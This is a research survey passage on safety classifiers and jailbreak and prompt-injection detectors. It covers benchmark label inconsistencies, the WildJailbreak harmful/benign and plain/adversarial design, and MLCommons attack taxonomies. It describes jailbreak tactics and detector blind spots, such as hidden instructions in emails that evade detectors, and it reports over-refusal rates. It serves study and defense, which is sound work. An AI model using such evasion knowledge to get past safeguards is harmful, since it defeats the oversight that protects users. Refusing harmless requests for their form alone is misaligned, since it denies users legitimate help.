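The choice between strict and loose mode hardly matters on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, whose requests are blatantly harmful. The loose mode is far better on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, and the strict mode is far better on Aegis. Aegis's annotators evidently flagged many borderline prompts of the kind that the other two datasets' annotators let pass. If the same kind of borderline prompt appears in all three, a binary classifier can match their labels only by recognising which dataset each prompt came from.

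F1 exaggerates or hides some of this, because it also depends on the share of unsafe prompts in a benchmark. Strict mode's extra flags lower F1 more where few prompts are unsafe. But that alone would not make strict mode score 15 points higher on Aegis.

The Qwen team created the "controversial" label with an experiment that resembles the 3 to 1 example. They had noticed that doubling the share of safe examples in training made their model more permissive about borderline prompts. They split their training data in half and used different mixes of safe and unsafe examples from the first half to train two kinds of model, one strict and one lenient. Both labelled the second half, and any prompt on which they disagreed became "controversial". The team then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure. The label therefore mostly means that the verdict changed with the mix of training examples,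 not necessarily that people disagree about the prompt.

The team also trained a mid-sized model without the third label:

| Benchmark | No controversial label | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |

On each of the three benchmarks, the model with only two labels scores between the strict and loose modes. It has learned a compromise that fits each benchmark less well than the better mode for that benchmark does.

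Qwen3Guard has a strict and a loose mode, and an operator can choose between them to suit a policy. For its headline comparison, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses whichever mode scores better on each benchmark, and the largest version averages 90.0 on English prompts. With one mode throughout, it averages 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing detector.

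When classifying responses, the two modes of the largest version score within two points of each other on six of seven benchmarks. The Qwen team suggests that dataset creators disagree more about prompts than about responses because some would let a borderline prompt through and rely on the model to answer it safely, while others would block it.

The benchmarks in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* differ in style as well as strictness. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes the difference in style by giving the same prompts several sets of labels. Human annotators, starting from a language model's suggestions, sorted 2,000 prompts into five tiers from benign to extreme. The strict definition counts every tier above benign as unsafe, and the loose one counts only the top two. Qwen3Guard's F1 was 19.2% lower under the loose definition than the strict one, even though the researchers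 chose a new threshold for each.

Part of this drop occurs because the loose definition counts fewer prompts as unsafe. Half of the prompts are benign and the other four tiers are equally large, so the unsafe share falls from 50% under the strict definition to 25% under the loose one. For a detector with a constant recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, this alone would lower F1 from 90 to 82. Qwen3Guard's drop is about twice as large, and most of the remainder probably comes from the change of definition. The drop of just over 8% that Ding and colleagues report for GPT-5 may come mainly from the smaller unsafe share.

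These tests concern how harmful a prompt must be before it counts as unsafe. Moving that threshold would do even less to resolve disagreement about whether "malicious" refers to harm or to technique, because a request for a farewell note in a jailbreak wrapper is not a milder version of a plain request for a rumour.

### Merging without mixing definitions

Some developers avoid combining the original labels. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) warns that merging labels directly would give a classifier inconsistent supervision. SingProbe's developers translate each dataset's labels into their own set of categories and have a language model check the result. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) used three models to relabel samples from nine datasets. All three models agreed on 20,133 samples, and human annotators decided the rest. Requiring the models to agree makes the labels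 more consistent, but mistakes that all three share will remain.

An older solution is to delete the difficult cases. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024) removed every Aegis prompt labeled "Needs Caution" from both the training and the test data, because it was unclear whether such prompts were safe. This makes the task easier and high scores easier to get, but users will still send such prompts.

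*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a classifier whose input includes the definition. Each training example comes with a question, such as whether the text promotes violence, and an instruction about how strict to be, which the developers adapt to the dataset. In the illustration, corpus A's requests would come with the question "Is this request harmful?" and corpus B's with "Does this contain an injection?" The labels would no longer contradict each other, and guessing the source from the phrasing would help the classifier less.

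### Confident misses when the attack changes

Operators usually choose a threshold once and keep it, even as the prompts change. In Fomin's LODO test, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on which dataset was left out. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three released detectors (ProtectAI's and the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2) with the threshold fixed as the type of attack changed.

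Biswas set each detector's threshold so that the detector flagged about 1% of the benign prompts in deepset's dataset, then used the same threshold on jailbreaks from jackhhao's dataset and on instructions hidden in emails and tables. Some of the hidden instructions inserted scams or misinformation. The others, which Biswas calls hijacks, changed the model's task without asking for anything harmful, for instance by making it answer in emoji. The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed.

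| Attack | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset's injections | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Hidden, harmful | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Hidden, harmless hijack | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |

The false positive rate also rose above 1%. ProtectAI's detector flagged 40% of the harmless documents and 46% of a set of benign prompts containing words typical of injections.

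Biswas's main result is that detectors gave very low scores to the attacks they missed. Each detector's score p is its estimate of the probability of an attack, and the severity S is the average of 1 − p over the attacks it missed. Wherever there were enough misses to measure it, S was between 0.99 and 1.00, although the share of missed attacks varied from 1% to 97%. A system that uses a low score as strong evidence of safety would therefore classify these attacks as almost certainly safe.

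However, the thresholds nearly guarantee a high S. They are 0.028 for ProtectAI's detector and 0.004 and 0.021 for the two versions of Prompt Guard. A detector misses an attack only if p is below its threshold, so S must be at least 0.972, 0.996 and 0.979 respectively. This makes the constant severity much less surprising. It is more telling that the detectors still miss most of the hijacks at such low thresholds. The larger Prompt Guard must have given 69% of them a probability below 0.4%.

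Calibration error, the usual check on a detector's confidence, may not reveal this problem. It measures how far a detector's probabilities are from the actual frequency of attacks. For the larger Prompt Guard on harmful hidden instructions, the error was 0.907 on the attacks alone but only 0.062 over all prompts, because benign documents outnumbered attacks 778 to 60.

Some of the misses come from disagreements about the definition. Prompt Guard 2 is meant to flag only explicit overrides, and a request for a translation in the last line of an email may not be one, though operators may still want to catch it. Biswas ran the hidden instructions on two language models with no other defence, and about two in five succeeded. Attacks the detectors missed succeeded about as often as those they caught.

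Biswas also varied harm and position separately, using harmless and harmful instructions, first alone and then inside a document. These are the average scores:

| Detector | Instruction | Alone | In a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | harmless | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | harmful | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| ProtectAI | harmless | 0.523 | 0.070 |
| ProtectAI | harmful | 0.226 | 0.086 |

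Prompt Guard's score depends mostly on whether the instruction is harmful, which is consistent with its tendency to flag plain harmful requests. Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content rather than to the structure of an injection. That conclusion fits ProtectAI's detector less well, because a harmless instruction scores higher than a harmful one when each is given alone.

ProtectAI's detector instead reacts strongly to the surrounding text. An instruction scored 0.007 on average when surrounded by 600 characters of coherent, harmless writing, but 0.600 when surrounded by the same amount of meaningless padding. The coherent text itself, rather than its length, must have lowered the score. If ordinary documents appeared mainly among the benign training examples, the detector may have learned to treat them as a sign of a harmless source.

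## Datasets that vary harm and technique separately

If harmful requests and jailbreak techniques always appear together in training, a classifier can't learn which one determines the label. Two datasets from 2024, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, avoid this by including both harmful and harmless requests among their plain prompts and among their jailbreak-style prompts.

### Building the four cells

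*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 prompts with responses for training chatbots to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The researchers, most of them at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, call plain prompts "vanilla" and jailbreak-like prompts "adversarial".

| Cell | Prompts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4 wrote requests in 13 risk categories |
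| Plain benign | 50,050 | GPT-4 wrote harmless requests with alarming keywords or sensitive topics |
| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | GPT-4 and Mixtral rewrote the plain harmful requests as jailbreaks |
| Adversarial benign | 78,706 | the same method, starting from the plain benign requests |

The jailbreak tactics came from real users. The researchers took conversations that OpenAI's moderation service had flagged in two public chat logs, and kept about 16,850 prompts that got a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these and described 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched the whole set for these tactics and new ones. It found about 105,000 instances, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 distinct tactics. A language model made each adversarial prompt by rewriting a plain one using two to seven tactics, mostly picked at random. For the harmful cell, two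 filters removed rewrites that were off topic or too mild.

Both labels therefore depend on how the researchers produced a prompt. A rewritten prompt gets the same label for its aim as the plain request it came from, and it is labeled adversarial because a model applied tactics to it.

Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, used the same method for WildGuardMix, which trains and tests a classifier instead of a chatbot. These are the synthetic prompts in its training part, WildGuardTrain:

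| Cell | With responses | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 6,062 | 10,451 |
| Plain benign | 2,931 | 3,086 |
| Adversarial harmful | 4,489 | 11,289 |
| Adversarial benign | 4,339 | 11,411 |

The adversarial prompts are split almost equally between harmful and benign. The plain prompts are 73% harmful, but another 9,491 prompts from older, human-written datasets are mostly benign and partly offset this imbalance. GPT-4 checked the labels, and in a sample of 500 items it agreed with human annotators 92% of the time on whether the prompt was harmful.

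The WildGuard classifier classifies whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal, but it has no output for technique. GLiGuard has one, but it gives safe prompts a default technique label, which presumably mislabelled thousands of the adversarial benign prompts in WildGuardTrain.

### Why harmless jailbreaks matter

If WildJailbreak had no adversarial benign prompts, every prompt in the form of a jailbreak would be harmful. A classifier could then catch 82,728 of the 132,778 harmful prompts (62%) with no false positives by flagging that form alone, so training on the dataset would favor this rule.

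With the missing cell restored, the same rule also flags 78,706 harmless prompts. Only 51% of the prompts it flags are harmful, compared with 50% of the plain prompts, so a prompt's form is nearly useless for predicting its label. The plain benign prompts similarly make vocabulary less useful for predicting the label, because they share keywords with the harmful ones.

*WildTeaming at Scale* tests this by leaving cells out of training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 300,000 general instructions plus WildJailbreak examples, with 50,000 from each cell in the full version. They then measured how often the model gave harmful answers and how often it refused harmless prompts. The plain requests in the test come from HarmBench and XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous.

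| Cells used in training | Harmful answers, plain | Harmful answers, jailbreaks | Refusals, plain benign | Refusals, adversarial benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 3.1% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Both harmful cells | 5.7% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| Both plain cells | 1.9% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Both adversarial cells | 20.8% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Plain harmful only | 5.0% | 58.2% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
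| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 54.8% |

The clearest comparison is between a model trained on both harmful and benign adversarial prompts and one trained on only the harmful adversarial prompts. The second model refused 54.8% of benign adversarial prompts, compared with 2.8% for the first. It also gave slightly fewer harmful answers to harmful adversarial prompts, 1.0% instead of 2.5%, but this improvement is small compared with the increase in refusals of benign prompts.

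Leaving out the plain benign cell did much less damage, raising refusals of XSTest's harmless questions only from 6.4% to 10.4%. The 300,000 general instructions probably explain the difference, because they already contain many ordinary requests but few, if any, harmless jailbreaks.

The table also shows that training a model to refuse one form of harmful prompt carried over little to the other. A model trained only on plain harmful requests still answered 58.2% of the jailbreaks, and one trained only on adversarial harmful prompts answered 32.1% of the plain requests. If a dataset labels both kinds "jailbreak" but contains mostly one, a model trained on it may handle the other badly.

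These are chatbots, and a classifier might react differently. Rao and colleagues ran a related test on WildGuard. Removing all the synthetic adversarial prompts lowered its F1 on adversarial prompts from 85.5 to 77.1. But they removed the harmful and benign prompts together, so the test can't show how much each group contributed.

### A test set that rewards flagging everything

WildJailbreak's training data is balanced, but its evaluation set is not. The set has 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts, 210 adversarial benign ones and no plain prompts at all. A rule that flags anything in the form of a jailbreak gets these results:

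accuracy = 2,000 / 2,210 = 90.5%

recall = 2,000 / 2,000 = 100%

false positive rate = 210 / 210 = 100%

Its F1 is 95.0. A program that flagged every prompt without reading it would score the same.

The count of 210 comes from the appendix of *WildTeaming at Scale*, which also reports that at least three annotators judged each of these prompts harmless. The main text gives 250, and the refusal rates in the ablation are all multiples of 0.4%, which fits 250 prompts but not 210. With 250, the rule's accuracy would be 88.9%.

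The ablation avoids the problem because its overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two cells, so the rule would score 50%. Anyone who downloads the set and computes ordinary accuracy or F1 will still have the problem.

Rao and colleagues also separate the two cells. They sent the evaluation prompts to Tulu 2, an open chatbot, and used several classifiers to check both the prompts and the responses. Whenever the classifiers found harm, a refusal replaced the answer.

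| Filter | Harmful prompts answered | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% |
| Aegis-Guard, stricter version | 12.4% | 16.0% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% |

The test has so few benign prompts that a single accuracy figure would hide most of the effect of Aegis-Guard wrongly flagging them. WildGuard's result is excellent, but the model had the advantage of training on prompts made by the same method as the test prompts.

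### Later uses of the design

In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) start from WildJailbreak and add prompts made with three other attack methods. PAIR has one model revise a prompt until another complies, PAP uses persuasion, and GPTFuzzer mutates known templates. The researchers apply each method to 10,000 harmful and 10,000 benign requests. They use the resulting dataset, ReSA, to train a model to draft a summary of its answer, check the summary against a safety policy, and only then reply or refuse.

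After filtering, ReSA has 80,426 examples. The share of harmful prompts is nearly the same for every technique:

| Form | Harmful | Benign | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 12,412 | 16,179 | 43% |
| WildJailbreak's tactics | 15,050 | 19,822 | 43% |
| PAIR | 3,359 | 4,003 | 46% |
| PAP | 3,999 | 4,823 | 45% |
| GPTFuzzer | 355 | 424 | 46% |

In ReSA, a prompt's technique gives almost no clue to whether its aim is harmful. Balancing harmful and harmless adversarial prompts only in total would not ensure this. If all the persuasion prompts were harmful and all the role-play prompts harmless, the totals could be balanced and a model could still learn to refuse persuasion prompts.

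However, the filtering adds a second definition of harm. Cao and colleagues had an uncensored model answer the harmful requests and kept only those whose answers Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe. For benign requests, they kept only those with safe answers. This would have removed any harmful request that Llama Guard 3 misjudged, so the remaining examples are probably easier than the original ones.

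In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) use the four cells but train on a single label. They convert each prompt into a vector and adjust the conversion so that prompts with the same label end up close together. They then group the harmful and the benign vectors separately and use the centre of each group as a prototype. A new prompt gets the label of the nearest prototype, with some adjustment of the threshold.

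Their detector is called a jailbreak detector, but its labels are "harmful" and "benign", so it should pass the wrapped farewell note and flag the plain rumour request. The WildJailbreak prototypes and test use only adversarial prompts. Of the test prompts, 51.77% are harmful, so a rule that flagged every adversarial prompt would be right only 51.77% of the time. This makes the test a much better measure of harm detection than the original evaluation set.

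After training on each dataset, the detector had an AUROC between 0.17 and 0.31 higher than Llama Guard 3's, but this comparison favours the detector because Llama Guard 3 had no such training. When Qiu and Li tested the detector on datasets it had not trained on, it was on average 1.59 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary classifier built on the same vectors.

### Harmless prompts with suspicious words

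NotInject tests a narrower kind of over-flagging. To build it, *InjecGuard* (2024) looked for words that are much more common in prompt injections than in other text, removed irrelevant ones and arrived at 113 trigger words. A language model then wrote harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three of these words. Because all 339 prompts are harmless, any flag is a false positive.

The results depend heavily on what a detector is for. In the test by Biswas, ProtectAI's detector flagged 46% of the trigger-word prompts, the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19%, and the smaller one flagged 13%. The low thresholds in that test must have raised all three figures. A general-purpose Qwen model, asked whether each prompt contained an injection, flagged 2.9%.

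Classifiers that look for harm do better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which presents a new one called LLaDA-Guard, breaks the false positives down by the number of trigger words:

| Classifier | One word | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |

The 0.9% represents a single prompt. IBM's Granite did worst, with its figure rising from 1.8% with one word to 10.6% with three. Low figures are unsurprising here, because words typical of injections have little to do with violence or fraud. They also don't show that a classifier is any good, since one that never flagged anything would score zero.

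NotInject's 339 benign prompts contain trigger words but don't attempt a jailbreak, so they are not quite adversarial benign prompts. A programmer who asks whether it is safe to ignore a compiler warning, for example, may use a trigger word but isn't trying to override anything. A detector could classify all 339 prompts correctly and still flag every harmless request that uses a jailbreak technique.

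### Harmless prompts on harmful topics

JailbreakBench's benign prompts vary harm but not technique. Each shares its topic with a harmful request, and neither prompt in the pair uses a jailbreak technique. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) found that these benign prompts were much harder to tell from harmful requests than ordinary chat was.

They measured how uncertain a language model is about the next token at each point in a prompt, using a prediction taken from a middle layer. The uncertainty is the entropy of that prediction:

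H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p(v) is the token's predicted probability. One of their scores is the share of steps at which the entropy falls, for Llama and Qwen, or rises, for Gemma. The table shows the AUROC of this score, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts.

| Harmless prompts | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat (ordinary chat) | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
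| WildJailbreak, benign part | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| JailbreakBench, benign part | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

With JailbreakBench as the harmless set, the score usually ranks the harmless prompt as more suspicious than the harmful one. Nikolenko and colleagues attribute this result to JailbreakBench's benign prompts being structured like attacks, and conclude that the score captures a prompt's structure rather than its harmfulness.

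A simpler explanation is that the score may just recognise short commands. The three harmful sets, AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, are lists of plain requests, so the positive class contains no jailbreaks. JailbreakBench's benign prompts probably resemble those requests in length and phrasing, but the chat prompts don't. The researchers acknowledge that prompt length affects entropy and leave a comparison with length alone to future work. If the WildJailbreak prompts came from its adversarial benign cell, then the detector scored the prompts written in the form of a jailbreak as the least like jailbreaks.

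### Harm and technique inside language models

Whether a classifier can learn separate labels for harm and technique depends partly on whether a model's internal activity represents the two separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a related pair, the harmfulness of a request and the model's tendency to refuse it.

They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole formatted prompt, which ends with a few markers after the instruction. They compared the model's mistakes with two reference groups, harmful instructions that it refused and harmless ones that it accepted. Harmful instructions that the model wrongly accepted lay closer to the refused harmful group at the end of the instruction, but closer to the accepted harmless group at the end of the prompt. Harmless instructions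 that it wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether these signals affect behaviour by adding each one while the model processed a harmless instruction followed by the question of whether the instruction could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness signal changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal signal mostly left it at "No".

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is not refusing it. The researchers replied that the refusal signal may produce words typical of refusals, not necessarily a decision to decline. That makes "refusal" a loose name for the signal, but it doesn't undo the contrast with the harmfulness signal.

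For some jailbreaks, the refusal signal was weak while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. A detector based on the harmfulness signal in the chatbot Qwen 2 detected 75% of the persuasion prompts that had successfully jailbroken the model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. This is good evidence that prompts can still be labelled as harmful when they use at least some jailbreak techniques. It doesn't show a separate signal for technique, because refusal is the model's behaviour rather than a property of the prompt.

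*JBShield* (2025) looks for technique more directly. It defines a "toxic concept" as the difference in activations between harmful and benign prompts, and a "jailbreak concept" as the difference between jailbreaks and plain harmful requests. The toxic concept is still present in jailbreaks, but the jailbreak concept appears to override its effect. The comparison lacks one of the four cells, adversarial benign prompts, so it can't show whether the jailbreak concept would also appear for the wrapped farewell note or only when there is something harmful to disguise.

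Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, come closest to testing the two labels. They separate a prompt's goal from its framing, and build pairs of prompts that share a goal but differ in framing, or the reverse. In their simplified account of a jailbreak, a model complies if

ω(F) · (r − b) > U

Here r − b lists the task's benefits minus its penalties, ω(F) gives the weight that the framing F puts on each consideration, and U is a threshold. Suppose a request scores 2 for usefulness and −3 for harm, and U is 0. With equal weights of 0.5, the total is −0.5 and the model refuses. A framing that shifts the weights to 0.8 for usefulness and 0.2 for harm raises the total to 1.0, and the model complies with the same request.

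The ReDAct module learns to split a model's activations into a goal vector and a framing vector. During training, prompts with the same goal get similar goal vectors, and prompts with the same framing get similar framing vectors. A penalty on overlap keeps the two vectors from storing the same information, and a third term ensures that together they can reproduce the original activations. A detector that flags unusual framing vectors did better than existing methods on several families of models. The goal and framing signals were strongest in different layers.

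Farzam and colleagues aim to separate the vectors only partially. They argue that some goals and framings don't fit together in a coherent prompt, so the two can't be fully independent, and that removing all the overlap could discard information a detector needs. Their method targets fluent rewording, so it may not extend to techniques such as encoding.

A single technique label is difficult mainly because techniques vary so much. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and trained probes on the activations of five models to predict which attempts would succeed. On kinds of attack included in training, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two. When the researchers left one attack method out of training and tested on it, average accuracy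 was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing.

This suggests that different jailbreaks work in different ways inside a model. But Kirch and colleagues predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed, not whether a prompt used a particular technique, and all their prompts were harmful. Recognising that a prompt uses role play may be much easier than predicting whether the role play will work.

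A classifier can probably learn a single harm label that holds across many techniques. A single yes-or-no label for technique looks less promising than training on many kinds of attack, each with harmful and harmless examples. WildJailbreak already has the labels to test directly whether a classifier can separate harm from technique. A developer could train one output for each, then check how often the harm output flags adversarial benign prompts and how often the technique output flags plain harmful ones.

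### Synthetic prompts and unclear aims

Language models wrote nearly all the prompts in the four cells, and users write differently, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. Only 1,888 of WildGuardTrain's 86,759 items come from its sample of real conversations, but in their ablation, removing those items lowered the classifier's F1 on ToxicChat's real prompts by 10.3 points.

The form label also has a weakness. In WildJailbreak, "adversarial" means that a model rewrote the prompt using tactics from the list, which range from telling the AI to drop its rules to adding a disclaimer or a joke. A prompt that combines two mild tactics may not look like a jailbreak to anyone, and a plain prompt could contain one of the tactics by chance.

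The harm label is less consistent than it looks in the table. *WildTeaming at Scale* defines plain harmful prompts as requests that could draw a harmful response, but benign prompts as ones with no harmful intent. Some prompts meet both definitions. In one of its examples of a harmful prompt, a user describes no bad purpose and asks for a diagnosis of their symptoms, including whether they have a psychotic disorder. A chatbot's answer might do harm, but the user probably just wants help.

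People disagree about such cases. For WildGuardMix's test set, three annotators judged each prompt, and their agreement on harm was 0.55 on a scale called Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If harmful and harmless answers were equally common, chance agreement would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.55 would mean that two annotators agreed on about 78% of prompts. The majority vote then gives each prompt a single label, which doesn't show whether one annotator disagreed.

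Rewriting a prompt as a jailbreak can make its aim even less clear. *WildTeaming at Scale* illustrates its adversarial benign cell with a harmless question about bias against left-handed people, to which a model has added coded language and an instruction to ignore earlier rules. The label comes from the original question, but an annotator who saw only the rewritten version might well wonder why anyone would ask it that way.

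## Taxonomies of attack techniques

A dataset that labels harm and technique separately still needs a rule for what counts as a technique. Role play, Base64 encoding and careful rewording share little besides their purpose, so many researchers sort techniques into categories instead of giving every jailbreak the same label. Their taxonomies differ in how they divide techniques and in whether a prompt can belong to several categories.

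### Hazards, attacks and risk

People often use "attack" both for the harm a user asks for and for the trick that gets a model to provide it. In version 0.7 of the MLCommons jailbreak project (February 2026), Maple and colleagues separate the two. They define a hazard as a potential source of harm, such as violent crime or a privacy violation, and an attack as a strategy for getting hazardous behaviour out of a model, such as encoding the request. Risk combines how likely a hazardous outcome is with how severe it would be.

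In the wrapped rumour request, the hazard is defamation and the attack is the wrapper. The risk depends on facts outside the prompt, including how often models comply and how the rumour would affect the colleague.

Maple and colleagues call hazard and attack categories orthogonal, meaning they can vary independently. For example, a user can request a rumour or a stolen password, and can make either request through role play or in Base64. A prompt can therefore have both a hazard label and an attack label, and neither can be inferred from the other.

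Category names don't always show whether they describe hazards or attack techniques. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) sorts prompts into 13 "attack categories", including phishing, keylogging and password cracking. Users want help with these activities, so MLCommons would call them hazards. *The Art of the Jailbreak* lists jailbreak tactics separately, and two of them, role play and adding context, account for most of the effective combinations in all 13 categories. This fits the claim that one technique can be used for many kinds of harm.

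Some cells in the grid of hazards and attack techniques are empty. MLCommons has a hazard category for specialised advice, which covers legal, medical, financial and electoral questions. Its rules let a system answer these questions fully if it adds a disclaimer that it isn't a professional. An attacker would ignore the disclaimer, so MLCommons left this hazard out of version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark.

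### The same request with and without an attack

Because hazards and attacks are separate, a tester can keep the harmful request fixed and add only the technique. Goel and colleagues did this in October 2025 for version 0.5 of the benchmark. They sent each system 1,200 plain requests, called seed prompts, from 12 hazard categories, then applied every attack in their collection to every seed prompt and sent the results to the same systems. A language model judged all the responses by the same rules.

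The 39 text-only systems answered safely 79.89% of the time without an attack and 60.07% of the time with one, a difference (the "resilience gap") of about 19.8 percentage points. Every system did worse under attack, and 35 of the 39 fell by at least one grade on a five-grade scale.

The size of the gap depends on which attacks the testers choose. Some attacks in version 0.5 had large effects and one had almost none, but all counted equally. If four attacks each lower the safe rate by 20 points, the gap is 20 points. Adding a fifth attack that does nothing lowers the gap to 16, although the system is just as vulnerable. Goel and colleagues concluded that the tested attacks must represent the ones people actually use, which was one reason for building a taxonomy.

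*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) repeated the paired test with eight open-weight models, 264 seed prompts and eleven usable attacks. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. The table shows the gap in version 0.5 and more detailed results from version 1.0 for some hazards.

| Hazard | Gap, v0.5 | Unsafe when plain, v1.0 | Unsafe under attack, v1.0 | Gap, v1.0 |
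|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 19.3 | 1.6% | 16.7% | 15.1 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 23.5 | 3.7% | 17.9% | 14.2 |
| Non-violent crimes | 22.3 | 8.9% | 20.5% | 11.6 |
| Defamation | 23.3 | 11.5% | 19.7% | 8.3 |
| Hate | 25.7 | 17.7% | 21.8% | 4.1 |
| Privacy | 21.3 | 17.7% | 20.6% | 2.9 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 15.3 | 14.1% | 16.1% | 2.0 |
| Sexual content | 6.4 | 20.3% | 17.7% | −2.6 |
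| All hazards | 19.8 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 7.6 |

The smaller overall gap doesn't show that models became safer, because the models, seed prompts, attacks and judge all changed. In version 1.0, the hazards with the fewest unsafe answers to plain requests had the largest gaps. Maple and colleagues explain that models refuse these requests most often, so an attack has more refusals to overcome. The rates for plain requests come from small samples, though. With 24 seed prompts per hazard and eight models, the 1.6% for violent crimes represents three unsafe responses.

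The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies that the average for the five larger ones was close to zero. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers to attacks than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that this may be because the models failed to understand the disguised requests, the judge failed to understand the answers, or the models recognised the jailbreak techniques and refused because of them.

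The last possibility matters for separating harm from technique. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of plain harmful requests but refuses everything in a jailbreak wrapper. Its safe rate rises from 90% to 100% under attack, so its resilience gap is −10 points, which counts as an excellent result. But it would also refuse to write the harmless farewell note if the request came in a wrapper. Detecting this mistake takes adversarial benign prompts, which the benchmark lacks because all of its seed prompts are harmful.

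The judge's errors also make the scores uncertain. In a check against human labels on 859 responses, the judge passed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The second rate cannot hold on the benchmark itself, because the judge would then have flagged 37.9% of responses even if all of them were safe, about twice the 18.65% that MLCommons reports. The judge probably flagged a smaller share of safe responses on the benchmark than in the check, so the published error rates cannot be used to correct the scores.

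### One category for each prompt

Version 0.7 came between these two benchmarks and contains no scores for models. MLCommons announced it as groundwork for later tests, which needed a principled way to choose attacks. Maple and colleagues set six requirements for a taxonomy that could do this:

1. It covers only attacks that a user makes through a single prompt.
2. Its top level groups attacks by how they work, not by the harm they cause.
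3. Each prompt belongs to exactly one of the most specific categories, called leaves.
4. Each category is subdivided by a single criterion.
5. Every category rests on concrete prompts that testers can run.
6. The categories together cover all the major families of attack.

The researchers built the taxonomy by drafting a tree of categories and collecting attacks from research papers, code repositories and practitioners' lists. They tried to place each attack in one leaf, and revised the definitions or the tree whenever an attack fitted several leaves or none. The final taxonomy has four families, eight categories and 17 leaves.

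| Family | Categories | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | plain; transferable | spelling or wording, while keeping the meaning |
| Encoding abuse | encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas | how the text represents or formats the request |
| Overt carriers | direct override; role play and templates | the open instructions around the request |
| Composition and ordering | context framing; fragment assembly | the arrangement of the parts of the prompt |

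"Wrapper" has a narrower meaning in this table than in the running example. MLCommons uses it for structured containers such as JSON, a common data format. In the table's terms, the paragraph around the rumour request is an overt carrier.

The taxonomy leaves out attacks that unfold over several messages or rely on other languages. It also excludes tampering with a model's training, breaking into the surrounding software, hiding instructions in web pages or documents, and deceiving people. These exclusions make tests easier to repeat, but a team labeling real conversations will need more categories.

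Requirement 3 works only if labellers can see the deciding feature in the prompt, and Maple and colleagues say that observable properties alone should determine the category. Their first split within the perturbation family, between plain and transferable perturbations, seems to break this rule. Someone makes plain perturbations by hand for one prompt, while transferable ones come from automated rewriting or repeated testing and are meant for reuse. A labeller who sees only a reworded request can't tell which process produced it.

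Maple and colleagues set a design goal that independent annotators should reach the same answer for every prompt. Where they describe the requirements and the construction process, they give no score for how often annotators agreed on a technique. The agreement scores in version 1.0 are for responses. Nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses, and their agreement was 0.88 on whether a response was unsafe, but only 0.63 on whether it helped someone carry out the harmful behaviour and 0.54 on whether it treated that behaviour as acceptable.

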